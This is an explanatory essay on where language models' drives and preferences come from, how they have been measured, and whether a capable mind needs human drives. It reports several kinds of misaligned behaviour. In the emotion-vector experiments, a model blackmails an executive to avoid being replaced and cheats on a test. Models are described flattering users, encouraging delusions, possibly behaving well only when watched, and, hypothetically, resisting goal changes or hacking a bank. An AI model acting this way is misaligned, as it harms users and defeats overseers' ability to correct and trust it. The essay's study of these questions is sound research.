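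### When the scoring stops

A company normally fixes a model's weights when it releases it. The reward model isn't part of the chatbot, so good answers no longer receive a reward. In Sequoia Capital's interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* (2026), Richard Sutton, who helped invent temporal-difference learning, objects that such a model has stopped learning altogether. It can still adapt within a conversation without changing its weights, because each answer depends on the text so far.

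Javed, Sutton's former student, mentions two exceptions, both from the coding company Cursor. As he understands it, Cursor collects data from many users and then changes the weights in a single update. If developers update a whole model after a single new example, it tends to lose much of what it has learned.

Values learned under the temporal-difference rule fade when rewards stop, but a released model keeps its trained tendencies because it no longer learns from the results of its actions. People continue both to have drives and to learn. Javed describes people who lose the sense of where their limbs are and can't walk at first. Over two or three years, they learn to walk again by watching their feet, presumably because they still want to get around.

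| | Child | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Source of reward | Innate reactions to such things as sugar and pain, and probably to other people and new things | Contractors' rankings, scores for completed tasks and users' approval |
| Order of stages | Drives first, then culture, with rewards throughout | Human text first, then chosen answers, then rewards |
| Body | Has needs, such as food and warmth, that affect what is rewarding | Has no body to keep alive |
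| What persists in use | Drives, learned values and the ability to learn more | Fixed weights and the text of the conversation |

### Culture first, rewards second

A child learns from an aunt's frown because frowns already bother the child. A language model, by contrast, processes a vast number of descriptions of frowns before training rewards or punishes any of its answers, so the rewards act on a network that culture has already shaped. The drift penalty builds this order into the training objective by penalizing the model for departing from what it learned earlier. The cyberneticist Francis Heylighen holds that all of a model's preferences are acquired.

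Developers train a language model before training it with rewards because a program that starts from scratch may earn too few rewards to learn from. In Patel's interview *Andrej Karpathy* (2025), Karpathy recalls trying to train a program at OpenAI to use web pages with a keyboard and mouse. It almost never earned a reward, like a program pressing buttons at random in *Montezuma's Revenge*. Developers now build such programs on top of a language model, which can do enough at the start to earn some rewards.

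Alan Turing (1950) proposed building a machine with a child's mind and educating it, instead of programming an adult mind. He guessed that a child's brain is like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", and hoped that this would make it easy to program. A reward would make the events that led up to it more likely to happen again, and a punishment would make the events before it less likely to. He noted that these definitions don't assume that the machine feels anything.

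But Turing thought that rewards and punishments carry too little information to be the only way of teaching a machine. A child who had to guess the words of the poem *Casabianca*, and was hit for every wrong guess, would take many blows to learn it. So the machine would also need "unemotional" channels, such as a language in which the teacher could give it orders. Turing suggested building it to carry out automatically any order it had classed as well established. If the teacher told it to do its homework, it would obey without wanting anything, so it too would satisfy only the weaker version of premise 1.

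Today's developers use both of Turing's channels, but they use the unemotional one first, and it provides most of the information. Steiner's experiments showed that Turing's notebook is a poor model of a newborn, but it better describes a network with random weights.

### Sutton's squirrel

In Patel's interview *Richard Sutton* (2025), Sutton argues that starting with text is a mistake, because prior knowledge has to be a first guess that experience can test. He says a pretrained model has learned what people tend to say, but when it produces a reply, nothing that follows can show that the reply was right, because the model has no goal that would make one reply better than another. When Patel suggests that its goal is to predict the next token, Sutton replies that this isn't a real goal, because predicting tokens doesn't change the world.

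He would rather build an agent that acts, observes the results and receives rewards for as long as it runs. Its designer could choose any reward. A chess program's might be winning, and a squirrel's might be getting nuts. He says animals in general seek pleasure and avoid pain. He would also reward the agent for improving its understanding of its environment, which is a form of intrinsic motivation. This agent would start with drives in the full sense and encounter human culture later as part of its experience.

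Sutton seems right that pretraining supplies no goal of this kind. But his argument applies less well to finished models, because reinforcement learning makes some answers better than others. Patel pointed out that models have reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton accepted that a model can have the goal of finding a proof, but said that learning how the physical world works is different.

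Sutton is less convincing about children. He says that animals never learn from examples of the correct output, and in the Sequoia interview he explains that nobody can show a child how to move her muscles to say "Paris". She hears the word and must find the movements herself. This resembles Heyes's point about raising an eyebrow. But Sutton also treats imitation as a small addition to trial and error, and says that understanding a squirrel would take us most of the way to understanding human intelligence. Patel replied with an example from the anthropologist Joseph Henrich. Hunting seals in the Arctic involves so many steps that nobody could work them all out alone, so each generation has to copy its elders. A theory of how a girl comes to object to cheating has to account for this kind of copying, even if a theory of squirrels perhaps doesn't.

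Sutton's best evidence comes from games. DeepMind's AlphaGo began by learning from human games of Go, but its successor AlphaZero used none and played better. Karpathy doubts that we can learn much about the real world from this, since Go is a simple, closed game.

### Evolution, upbringing or neither

Karpathy (2025), in *Animals vs Ghosts*, also argues that the animals Sutton uses as examples don't start from scratch. A newborn zebra can run after its mother within a few dozen minutes, which it couldn't do if it had to learn by moving its muscles at random. Evolution has already prepared its brain. Developers can't rerun evolution, so they pretrain models on internet text instead, which Karpathy calls "our crappy evolution". He thinks this produces "ghosts", imperfect replicas of people distilled from their documents, rather than animals. Further training might make these ghosts more like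 animals, or they might stay as different from animals as planes are from birds.

When Patel interviewed Karpathy, he reasonably objected that evolution can't have given us much knowledge, since genes can't specify every connection in the brain. He argued that it gave us a way to acquire knowledge, whereas pretraining fills a model with facts. Karpathy answered that pretraining does both, because learning to predict text also builds circuits that can pick up new patterns from a prompt. He would like to remove much of the knowledge and keep those circuits.

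In *Learning to Learn a Language*, Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich (2026) show that a model can acquire an ability to learn from text before it encounters any human culture. They trained a fairly small model without any human text. Each training sequence came from a different, randomly generated program, so the model could not memorise patterns and had to learn how to work out new ones. They then fixed its weights and gave it Wikipedia text in six languages. Its loss began at 8 bits per byte (a byte is a small unit of stored text), which is no better than guessing, and fell to between 0.9 and 2.4 bits after a million bytes, depending on the language. The paper is a new preprint, and predicting bytes is very different from holding a conversation.

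Other experiments also suggest that evolution mainly passes on a better way of learning. *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics* (2025) reports that networks put through simulated evolution had no better baseline performance but learned about ten times faster, at least on small problems. In *Model Connectomes*, Kotar and Tuckute (2025) used an evolution-like stage to produce a wiring pattern for a language model, which then learned from only 100 million tokens. The model performed as well as or better than two similar models without the inherited wiring.

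But evolution also gave children rewards. Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich's model can learn the patterns of Hindi, but it has no reward that makes it value a story about kindness more than a list of prime numbers.

The content of pretraining looks more like upbringing, since it consists largely of things people have told one another. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a spurt in the complexity of a model's language at a stage corresponding to ages one to two, and reports that models' internal representations develop in a similar order to those in children's brains. However, according to *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* (2026), such resemblances are only correlations. To show that the same process is at work, researchers would have to change the training and check whether development changes as their theory predicts. A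 modern model also learns from far more language than a child does, tens of trillions of words compared with tens of millions, according to Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich.

A more important difference for values is that nobody reacts to the model during pretraining. The people who wrote its training text weren't addressing it, and no one shows approval when it predicts a kind remark. It has to predict both what a bully says next and what a teacher says next.

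Pretraining doesn't closely match either evolution or upbringing. It comes first, as evolution does, and supplies much of what upbringing teaches, but it doesn't supply anything like hunger or a wish for company. If a model has anything equivalent, it must have come from rewards in later training, or from text by and about people who have those drives.

### The detached lever

Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that raising a machine kindly would not be enough to make it kind. His essay *Detached Lever Fallacy* takes its name from a television show that someone had described to him. The heroes capture an alien ship that can pass through asteroids, find the lever that makes it do so, and install the lever in their own ship, which can then pass through asteroids too. In reality, the lever would be useless without the machinery it controls.

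Yudkowsky thinks children respond to loving parents because evolution has equipped them to respond to kindness. Similarly, an animal that grows a thick coat only in cold weather needs more genetic machinery than one that always has a thick coat, because it also has to sense the cold and respond to it. Absorbing a culture takes machinery too, and he gives the example of a lizard, which couldn't do it even if it were sent to college. Nor would loving parents change a machine whose only goal was to make as many paperclips as possible.

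Language models show that part of this argument was wrong. Yudkowsky wrote that for an AI to resent low status as people do, "the response would have to be explicitly programmed", and he doubted that anyone would write such a program line by line. Nobody did, yet a pretrained model can continue an insult with an angry reply and a kind letter with a grateful one, because that is what people usually write. Human drives shaped the text, so learning to predict it was enough to reproduce many of the responses.

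Verbal instruction would do nothing for a network with random weights. It works on a language model only because pretraining has given the model the ability to respond to it, and the same pretraining makes the model able to produce cruelty. OpenAI then used contractors to train GPT-3 to favour helpful answers. Ouyang and colleagues found that the resulting model, InstructGPT, produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for respect, but did no better on two tests of social bias.

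In *Can't we just train it to act like a human?* (If Anyone Builds It), Soares and Yudkowsky argue that imitating a trait is different from having it, since an AI that imitates a drunk person doesn't get drunk.

Drunkenness is a good example for the view that imitating something differs from having it, because being drunk means having alcohol in your blood, and acting drunk can't put it there. Chess supports that view less well, since a program that could imitate a grandmaster's moves in any position would play as well as a grandmaster. If kindness means feeling sorry for people, a perfect imitation might lack it completely. But kindness could also mean reliably helping people, even when that takes some sacrifice and nobody is looking, and then a perfect imitation would be just as useful as the real thing.

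Developers can't check that an imitation is perfect, though. A model might behave well only while somebody is watching, like the girl who plays fair only to be invited back. The comparison with drunkenness also suggests a sober performer with aims of his own. Nothing in the stages of training either shows or rules out that a model has such hidden aims.

Soares and Yudkowsky say that ChatGPT seems to lead mentally unwell people deeper into psychosis, which a kind friend wouldn't do. They take this as evidence that AIs end up with different values from ours. But if developers select models for pleasing users, as Karpathy says, a model might encourage a delusion because agreeing with people usually pleases them. In that case, the later rewards would be the cause, and the kindness the model learned from text might have been adequate. Both explanations fit the same conversations, so only experiments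 on trained models could show which is right.

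## Preferences and emotions measured in language models

If you ask a chatbot whether it would rather write a poem or fill in a spreadsheet, it will probably pick the poem. It might have something like a drive to write poems. But its training text contains many complaints about spreadsheets, so it might only be giving the answer people usually give.

An actor playing a starving man can also talk about food as convincingly as a man who is really starving. Four tests help to tell them apart:

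1. Stability across wording. The starving man wants bread however you phrase the question.
2. A causal effect on choices. If you take away his hunger, he chooses differently.
3. A cost. He will give up something else he values to get bread.
4. Persistence without a prompt. He looks for bread even when nobody has mentioned food.

A good actor playing a hungry man passes the first test and may pass the second, because his actions on stage depend on his thoughts about hunger. But he won't spend his own wages on a prop loaf, and he stops looking for bread when the play ends.

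The four tests can't show that a preference is unlearned. A girl who refuses to cheat when nobody is looking would pass all of them, though she learned that value from other people.

### Ranking five hundred outcomes

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 language models which of two outcomes they would prefer, using pairs drawn from a list of 500. The list included a 10% fall in global poverty, an asteroid strike and "You receive a kayak". The researchers presented each pair in both orders and recorded how often the model chose each outcome.

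They then looked for a single ranking that would explain the choices. Their formula gives every outcome x an average value, μ(x), and a variance, σ²(x), for how much that value wobbles from one answer to the next:

chance of choosing x over y = Φ([μ(x) − μ(y)] / √[σ²(x) + σ²(y)])

Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which turns 0 into 50% and large positive numbers into nearly 100%. Suppose a kayak has an average value of 1, a horse 0.5 and ten dollars 0, and every variance is 0.5. The model should choose the kayak over the horse 69% of the time, the horse over the money 69% of the time, and the kayak over the money 84% of the time. If it usually chose the money over the kayak but kept its other two preferences, its choices would form a cycle, and no set of values could fit them.

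A model that chose at random would show circular preferences, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, in a quarter of all sets of three options. In the largest models, the figure was below 1%. Larger models also chose their top-ranked option more often when they could answer freely. On questions such as which painting they would save from a burning museum, the largest models did so more than 60% of the time.

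Some of the rankings were disturbing. Mazeika and colleagues inferred from many separate choices that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it ranked its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American.

To test whether the rankings were stable, the researchers translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, changed the wording, relabelled the options and placed the questions within pages of software code. The rankings hardly changed. But the researchers report these checks only for GPT-4o and its smaller version, and every variation still forced a choice between two options. *Style over Story* (2025), a study of which stories models prefer, cites other work in which trivial changes to a prompt shifted models' answers to personality questionnaires.

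*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) challenges the idea that a language model's preferences form a single ranking. A model with one ranking will sometimes contradict itself because its answers are partly random. The study estimates how much inconsistency this randomness could cause and finds more inconsistency than that, even when the wording and order stay the same. This counts against a single scale of value but not against preferences in general, since a person who is generous to friends and merciless at cards would also need more than one ranking.

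### Preferred prizes, no extra effort

A model that really wants one outcome more than another might work harder to bring about the one it prefers. Zhou and Ackerman tested this on seven models in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026). They first ranked each model's preferences in four areas, such as which countries' people it would save. The rankings were coherent, correctly predicting 94% of choices that the researchers hadn't used to produce them.

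The models then entered writing competitions. The prompt promised that a sponsor would fund an outcome if the model's entry won. This outcome came from either the top third or the bottom third of that model's ranking. The entries were essays, grant summaries, reports on technical failures and translations from Chinese. A panel of three AI judges compared 8,400 pairs of entries without seeing the promised outcomes. Zhou and Ackerman also changed the prompt in other ways to check that the judges could detect a difference in quality.

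| Change to the prompt | How often the changed version won |
|---|---|
| A preferred outcome instead of a dispreferred one | 51.2% |
| A plea for great effort | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer instead of "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| A harmful cause instead of no stated outcome | 40.5% |

The first figure is no better than chance. A plea for effort improved the models' work, so they weren't already doing their best. Their stated preferences therefore don't seem to have made them try harder.

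The models wrote worse for harmful causes, even after the researchers excluded outright refusals. Developers had probably trained the models to avoid the chosen causes, so the worse writing may be a mild form of refusal rather than a sign of what the models want.

Preferences may affect some kinds of behaviour more than others. Zhou and Ackerman describe a study by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences matched the donations they recommended and the requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks. *Value Leakage* (2026) reports that when a task would lead to a donation, how long models persisted depended on who would receive it. A model writing an essay in one go has no chance to give up, which might explain why the competitions found no effect.

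### Choosing a task and then doing it

A model's choice may also be better evidence of its preferences if the model has to act on it. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) made 20 models choose between tasks and then perform the one they chose. The models tended to prefer technical work to estate agents' work, explaining a concept to giving relationship advice, and well-written prompts to badly written ones. More capable models had stronger and more consistent preferences. Many models also preferred leisure, which Wang and colleagues say the models' training objectives don't explain.

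*Social Priors* (2026) uses the same method to compare 30 creative tasks with 30 tedious ones, and calls tedium the largest known preference in this field. It also lets the models refuse both tasks. But it isn't obvious that doing a dull task is bad for a model. A person who chooses an afternoon of data entry loses that time and ends up tired, but we don't know that a model gives up anything it wants.

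Developers have run similar tests. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, a document published in May 2025 describing how the company tested the model, reported that the model consistently avoided harmful tasks and preferred creative, helpful and philosophical ones. Anthropic also let two copies of the model talk to each other with almost no instructions. In at least 90% of these conversations, the copies soon began discussing consciousness or their own existence.

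Letting two copies of a chatbot talk to each other is one of the closest things to a test of whether a model keeps pursuing something without a prompt, but the copies don't necessarily want to discuss the topic they drift towards. They may have discussed consciousness because people often write about AIs wondering whether they are conscious, and each copy's remarks also prompted the other to continue.

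Anthropic tested task preferences again for the system card of Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model. According to *Task Preferences*, a set of notes on the card, the test compared 3,600 artificial tasks in pairs. In every model tested, the best predictors of preference were how helpful, harmless and difficult a task was. Mythos Preview favoured difficult tasks more strongly than the others did, and was the first model with a significant preference for tasks that gave it room to explore by itself. *Section 5*, notes by the same writer, reports that its answers about its circumstances were harder to change by nudging than those of earlier models, and that its stated preferences matched its internal representations of emotion.

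### Coins, points and described pain

Because animals can't talk, biologists test what they will give up to avoid something unpleasant. Robert Elwood and Mirjam Appel gave hermit crabs small electric shocks inside their shells, and the crabs were more likely to abandon the kind of shell they liked less. If leaving were a simple reflex, they should have left both kinds equally often.

In 2024, Geoff Keeling, Winnie Street and colleagues adapted this idea for language models. They asked models to score as many points as possible in a simple game, but told them that the best-scoring option came with a certain amount of pain, or that a worse one came with pleasure. Several models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, chose the best-scoring option until the described pain or pleasure passed some level, then mostly switched to the other. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro avoided pain at any level, but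 usually preferred points to pleasure.

The pain and the points existed only as words in the prompt. Most people would accept fewer points to avoid agony, so a model could make the same choices by predicting what people would do. Nobody has shown that a model needs points the way the crab needs the shell it gives up.

*Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025) tested models in a virtual environment where they could read letters on different subjects, and varied the costs and rewards, in coins, of reading them. Models sometimes chose the content they preferred even when another option would have made them more efficient at the reading task. The models may just have been choosing between actions that earned more or fewer coins, as the researchers acknowledge, but the researchers would then expect every model to maximise coins in every condition.

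A better experiment would first establish that a model works for some reward without being told to, then make it trade away some of that reward.

### Signs of curiosity

In 2024, Akshay Krishnamurthy and colleagues tested whether language models explore when doing so would earn them more reward. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 played a game in which they repeatedly chose one of several buttons, each with a different, unknown chance of giving a reward. A player who explores too little can give up on a good button too early. Only GPT-4 explored well, and only when the prompt asked it to reason step by step and included a summary of the results so far.

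In 2025, Lan Pan, Hanbo Xie and Robert Wilson tested models on *Little Alchemy 2*, a game in which players combine elements such as water and fire to discover new ones. Most did worse than people, though OpenAI's o1, which reasons at length before it answers, did better. The weaker models mainly tried elements they were unsure about. People also looked for elements likely to allow many further combinations, a goal similar to the reward that Belikov calls empowerment.

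These models are now old, and newer ones may explore much better. But even a perfect score wouldn't show that a model values discovery, because the game's instructions were to discover things. Soares's distinction between curious behaviour and a drive to discover applies here.

Mythos Preview's preference for tasks with room to explore is more relevant, because it could have picked other tasks. Even so, it explored only after someone offered it the choice, whereas a curious child bangs a ball on her tray without being prompted. Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) argue in *On the Creativity of AI Agents* that the most creative results from today's language models depend on careful prompting, and that the output tends to become bland without it.

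### The "desperate" vector

*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments at Anthropic that, unlike the ones above, changed something inside the model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers had the model write 1,200 short stories about each of 171 emotions without naming the emotion. While a model processes text, its network computes a long list of numbers for each token. The researchers averaged these numbers over the stories about each emotion, subtracted the average for all the emotions, and removed patterns that also appeared in neutral text. This left one *vector* for each emotion, a pattern of numbers that tends to appear when the text involves that emotion.

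The vectors responded to meaning, not just to emotional words. The "terrified" vector was more active when a user reported feeling great after taking 8,000 milligrams of the painkiller Tylenol than after taking 1,000, though the messages differed by only one digit.

To find out whether the vectors influence choices, the researchers asked the model to choose between 64 activities, in every possible pair and in both orders, for a total of 4,032 questions. They converted the answers into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. "Be trusted with something important to someone" scored 2,465, formatting data into tables scored 1,374, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583. Activities that activated the "blissful" vector tended to score high (a correlation of 0.71), and those that activated the "hostile" vector tended to score low (−0.74).

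Next, they added a vector while the model read the descriptions of half the activities. Adding the "blissful" vector raised those activities' ratings by 212 points on average, and adding the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, this means that if the model had chosen an activity half the time, it would choose it about 77% of the time with "blissful" and 15% with "hostile". Across the 35 vectors they tried, the ones most closely associated with preference had the largest effects.

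The vectors affected more serious behaviour too. In one test, the model played a company's email assistant that was about to be replaced, and it learned that the executive in charge was having an affair. In another, it had to write a program fast enough to pass an unreasonable speed test, and could cheat with a shortcut that worked only on the test's examples. The researchers added or subtracted a small amount of each vector:

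| Change | Blackmailed the executive | Cheated on the speed test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 30% |
| More "desperate" | 72% | 100% |
| Less "desperate" | 0% | 0% |
| More "calm" | 0% | 0% |
| Less "calm" | 66% | 100% |

The blackmail figures come from an early version of the model, because the final version too often recognised the scenario as a test. The cheating result was more general. Across seven impossible programming tasks, the cheating rate rose from about 5% when "desperate" was strongly reduced to about 70% when it was strongly increased. With "desperate" increased, the model often cheated without writing anything that sounded desperate.

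Adding either "happy" or "sad" reduced blackmail, so the effect did not depend simply on whether the emotion was positive or negative. Adding "happy", "loving" or "calm" made the model more likely to flatter users, and subtracting them made it harsher. With "loving" added, it told a user who believed his paintings predicted the future that he might have extraordinary intuition.

This is the best evidence in these studies on the second test. But a good imitation would also have causes inside the model. A novelist writing convincingly about a desperate man has to keep the man's desperation in mind, and it affects what the man does in the story. Sofroniew and colleagues describe the assistant as a character in much this sense. The vectors that represent the assistant's emotions also represent those of the user and of people in stories, and none are specific to the assistant.

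They also found no lasting emotional state. The vectors mostly track the emotion relevant to the next few words, whereas a person who has had bad news stays sad while reading a cheerful sentence. The model can still use earlier parts of the conversation, so it may reconstruct a mood each time one is needed. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) objects that emotions in living things also reorganise attention, motivation and the speed of decisions, and that Claude's representations affect its output without doing this.

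### The four tests applied

| Finding | Stable across wording | Causal effect on choices | Cost | Without a prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rankings of outcomes (Mazeika and colleagues) | Mostly, in two models | Predict some free answers, but don't improve writing | Not tested | Not tested |
| Choices between tasks (Wang and colleagues) | Consistent, especially in capable models | The model does what it chose, but nobody changed the preference | None that we know the model minds | Not tested |
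| Points and described pain | Differs between models | Described pain changes some choices | Only if the model values points | Not tested |
| Exploration | Depends heavily on the prompt | Not tested | Not tested | Little sign of it |
| Emotion vectors (Sofroniew and colleagues) | Respond to meaning, not just words | Strong | Not tested | No lasting state found |

The evidence is weakest on the last two tests, which an actor would find hardest to pass. It is weak partly because few people have run these tests. A chatbot normally does nothing until somebody writes to it, so it has few chances to pursue something unprompted.

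### Where the preferences come from

The preferences could come from human text, from reward training, or from statements that developers deliberately trained models to make.

The best evidence that these preferences come from human text is from the *base model*, which has only been pretrained. Sofroniew and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5's base model about the same 64 activities, and its preferences were very similar to the finished model's. Mazeika and colleagues also found that larger models from different companies have increasingly similar rankings, and they suspect this is because the models' pretraining text overlaps. Learning from human text would also explain why a model without a body has preferences about physical activities such as kayaking.

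Pretraining text is no longer purely human, however. The base model already answered as an AI assistant made by Anthropic when the researchers asked how it felt about Anthropic withdrawing it. Some of its preferences may therefore come from text by or about earlier chatbots.

Reward training best explains the differences between the two versions. The finished model liked unsafe and dishonest activities less than the base model did, as its developers intended. Mythos Preview's preference for helpful and harmless tasks also fits this explanation, and its liking for difficult, independent work may come from training on such tasks. Human text explains a preference for leisure more easily than rewards for useful work do, since most people who write about leisure are in favour of it.

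The third explanation applies mainly to what models say about themselves. In *Opus 4.7 Part 3*, the AI newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz reviews Anthropic's tests of a later model and concludes that it answers questions about its welfare as if it had been trained to answer them. If so, its answers are better evidence of Anthropic's choices than of the model's preferences.

But such training can change more than how a model talks. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) reports that small models trained on contrasting first-person reactions also differed in other ways, including how much they claimed in a negotiation and how often they expected bad treatment. In one comparison, their stated confidence differed by 1.4 to 2.5 points on a nine-point scale. So teaching a model to say it is worried may also make it act more like a worried person.

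### Suleyman's objection

Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, thinks Anthropic is creating the evidence that might persuade people that Claude has feelings. In a 2026 article in Mint, he criticises Claude's "constitution", in which Anthropic sets out the character it wants the model to have. Anthropic writes there that Claude's moral status is a serious question and that the company cares about Claude's wellbeing. Suleyman is not surprised that a model trained on this document produces fluent statements about its distress and satisfaction. He wants companies to build systems that don't claim to have feelings.

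The base model's answers partly support him. It said it had no personal desires or fears about its own existence when asked about being withdrawn. After further training, it said that if it had something like continuous experience, there was "something unsettling about obsolescence". So its preferences between activities mostly came before the further training, but some of its talk about its own feelings came afterwards.

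Suleyman goes further, writing that in language models "description is all there is". The cheating experiment is strong evidence against this if he means that nothing inside a model corresponds to its emotional language, because adding "desperate" made the model cheat more often even when it described no desperation. If he means that models feel nothing, the experiment doesn't contradict him, and Sofroniew and colleagues don't claim that it does.

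Whether a model has preferences is a separate question from whether it is conscious. A chess program, for example, can play to win without enjoying it. Suleyman argues that feelings depend on a living body and its chemistry, so simulating a feeling does not produce one, any more than simulating a hurricane damages a roof. Even if he is right, a model could have stable preferences, give up other things to satisfy them, and pursue them unprompted.

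Asking a model whether it is conscious doesn't settle the question either. Mowshowitz reports in *Claude Opus 5* that the model Claude Opus 5 estimated a 41% chance that its welfare matters morally. Its estimate fell to between 15% and 35% after Anthropic gave it internal documents to read, including a draft of its system card.

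## Whether a capable mind can do without human drives

Suleyman may be right that language models feel nothing, but a machine can be very good at what it does without feelings. Stockfish, a chess program, beats the best human players and gets no pleasure from winning. Some researchers expect a machine could outdo people at everything without feeling anything. Others think intelligence depends on values, or that any capable machine would end up with some human drives because they are so useful.

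### Any goal with any intelligence

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, calls the first view the *orthogonality thesis*. It holds that a mind with almost any level of intelligence could in principle have almost any final goal, meaning one it pursues for its own sake. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at predicting, planning and finding means to ends. A highly intelligent machine might therefore have only one final goal, to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

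Much depends on that definition. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about all his future pain except pain on Tuesdays. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight ache on Wednesday, even though he suffers like anyone else when Tuesday comes. Parfit thought this irrational. Bostrom takes no side, but points out that the man could still be an excellent planner. Similarly, there may be moral truths that move everyone who fully understands them, but a machine might plan superbly without understanding them.

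Bostrom's thesis fits with Hume's view that a fact motivates us only if we care about it, because a machine could then learn any number of facts without gaining a new goal. But the thesis doesn't depend on Hume being right. Even if some beliefs can motivate by themselves, a strong enough existing desire could outweigh them.

Bostrom allows a few exceptions to his thesis. A very simple mind couldn't hold complicated goals, and an intelligent mind that strongly wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis is about which minds are possible, not which are easy to build. Bostrom adds that a machine that counts sand would be easier to build than one with human values, but this is doubtful for machines that learn their own concepts. Turner's example of trees suggests that programmers would struggle to attach a goal to any learned concept, whether sand or kindness. It is much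 easier to reward something a computer can read directly, such as a bank balance.

### A mind that wants titanium cubes

Someone might accept all this and still expect a very intelligent machine to notice what it was missing. If it understood how good happiness feels, wouldn't it want some? Soares and Yudkowsky answer on the website If Anyone Builds It with an AI that wants only to fill the universe with small titanium cubes. The AI could rewrite itself to want happiness too. It correctly foresees that it would then be happy and would never want to change back. It refuses anyway, for these reasons:

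1. It takes whichever action it expects to lead to the most cubes.
2. If it wanted happiness too, it would spend some of its resources on being happy.
3. It could have made cubes with those resources.
4. So rewriting itself would lead to fewer cubes.

The AI judges a change to its goals by what it wants now, so the approval of its future self makes no difference. People do the same. If a pill would make you care only about titanium cubes, you would beg to stay that way after taking it, but that gives you no reason to take it now.

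The argument works, but its first premise assumes a capable mind that wants only cubes. It shows that such a mind would keep wanting only cubes, but not that anything could become so capable while caring only about cubes. Soares and Yudkowsky need the orthogonality thesis for that second claim.

Stockfish gives the thesis some support, since it predicts and plans well without pleasure or pain. But chess is a small, closed world, and even there Stockfish has a starting drive in a thin sense, because it needs some way to score positions to choose between moves.

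Soares and Yudkowsky also describe a more complex mind, which cares about 200 strange things, such as symmetry and computer code that uses little memory, and adds them up into a score. When a plan turns out badly, this mind changes its predictions without needing a painful feeling. The temporal-difference rule likewise represents a disappointment only as a negative number. They suggest that pain began as a reflex, like a thermostat's, and grew into a general "Don't Do That Again" signal as evolution added a mammalian brain to a reptilian one, and then human intelligence. That history resembles the triune brain theory, which Byrnes calls rubbish, but their main point, that a mind can learn without pain, doesn't depend on it.

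The first premise also allows the AI to change its goals when doing so would produce more cubes. Bostrom gives the example of promises. Suppose the AI can make 1,000 cubes alone, or 1,500 with a partner who will deal only with someone who values keeping promises for its own sake. If keeping its promises would reduce that total by 100, the AI still gains 400 cubes by adopting the value. So a mind that started with no sense of honour could choose to acquire one, provided the partner could check that the change was real. A machine powerful enough to need no partners would not have this reason to change.

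### Which drives are optional

In *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 3. Two subsystems*, Byrnes sorts the drives a programmer could put into a brain-like machine into three classes. Class A contains the drives needed for general intelligence, class B contains all other human drives, and class C contains any other drives a programmer might invent.

| Drive | Class | Reason for putting it there |
|---|---|---|
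| Curiosity | A, with a question mark | A beginner probably needs it, though an experienced planner may not |
| Pain | B | Children who couldn't feel pain seemed to have normal intelligence |
| Empathy | B | Some sociopaths are highly capable |
| Status-seeking | B | Capable people differ widely in their social drives |
| Raising a bank balance | C | No animal has this drive, but a programmer could easily add it |

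Byrnes doubts that curiosity alone would be enough. A curious machine might study the shapes of clouds forever, or the endless patterns that some simple mathematical rules produce. So he suggests that class A may also include a drive to attend to people, speech and technology. Newborns' brainstems seem to direct their attention to faces and voices. Language models don't need such a drive, because their developers train them almost entirely on human writing.

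His evidence for class B comes partly from two or so high-functioning sociopaths he has known well. They understood science, language and other people, and carried out elaborate plans. They could also say which actions were honourable, but knowing this didn't motivate them. Byrnes adds that social drives differ greatly among people with autism, people with schizophrenia, and a woman known as SM, who has no amygdala and almost no negative social emotions, yet all of them have general intelligence.

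These cases show that people can lose or lack particular social drives and still be intelligent, but not that a mind could lack all of them at once. Byrnes himself thinks that sociopaths have some social drives, since they are more interested in manipulating people than toys. They also grew up among people with the usual drives, who talked to them and taught them. A machine might get the same teaching from text, but we can't learn from a sociopath's childhood whether that would be enough.

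If Byrnes is right, developers in a hurry will combine class A with class C, since nobody knows how to program most of class B and a machine can be useful without it. A drive to increase a company's bank balance would work well at first. Later, the machine might become clever enough to raise the balance by borrowing money or hacking into the bank's website.

### Why other people's pain hurts

If you see someone drop a rock on their toe, you may wince. In *Human Values Are Contingent*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, Soares and Yudkowsky guess that this is a side effect of how our ancestors predicted one another. They needed to know who was about to betray them, and the easiest method was to use their own brains as a model of someone else's. In their account, evolution never fully separated this modeling from our ancestors' own feelings, so imagining another person's pain hurt a little.

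Soares and Yudkowsky argue that an AI can't take this shortcut because it doesn't start with a humanlike brain. It also has no toes, so it must learn what stubbing one does to people as a fact about something unlike itself. Even intelligent aliens might lack our general goodwill. If they had become good at mathematics before they lived in large groups, evolution might have made them help only relatives, each in exact proportion to shared descent.

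Soares and Yudkowsky think that culture added further accidents. In their view, the Christian belief that God made all people helped to end slavery, and this belief spread partly because it gave Christians a reason to convert foreigners. They doubt that every possible history would have led humanity to the idea of equal moral worth. This part of the argument is weaker because we have only one history and can't check where another would have led.

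Byrnes would probably object to their explanation of the wince. In a reply to Millidge, he argued that a brain should learn to stop reacting to other people's injuries, since they never hurt it. If he is right, human empathy needs a dedicated circuit to sustain it, and a machine is even less likely to acquire empathy by accident.

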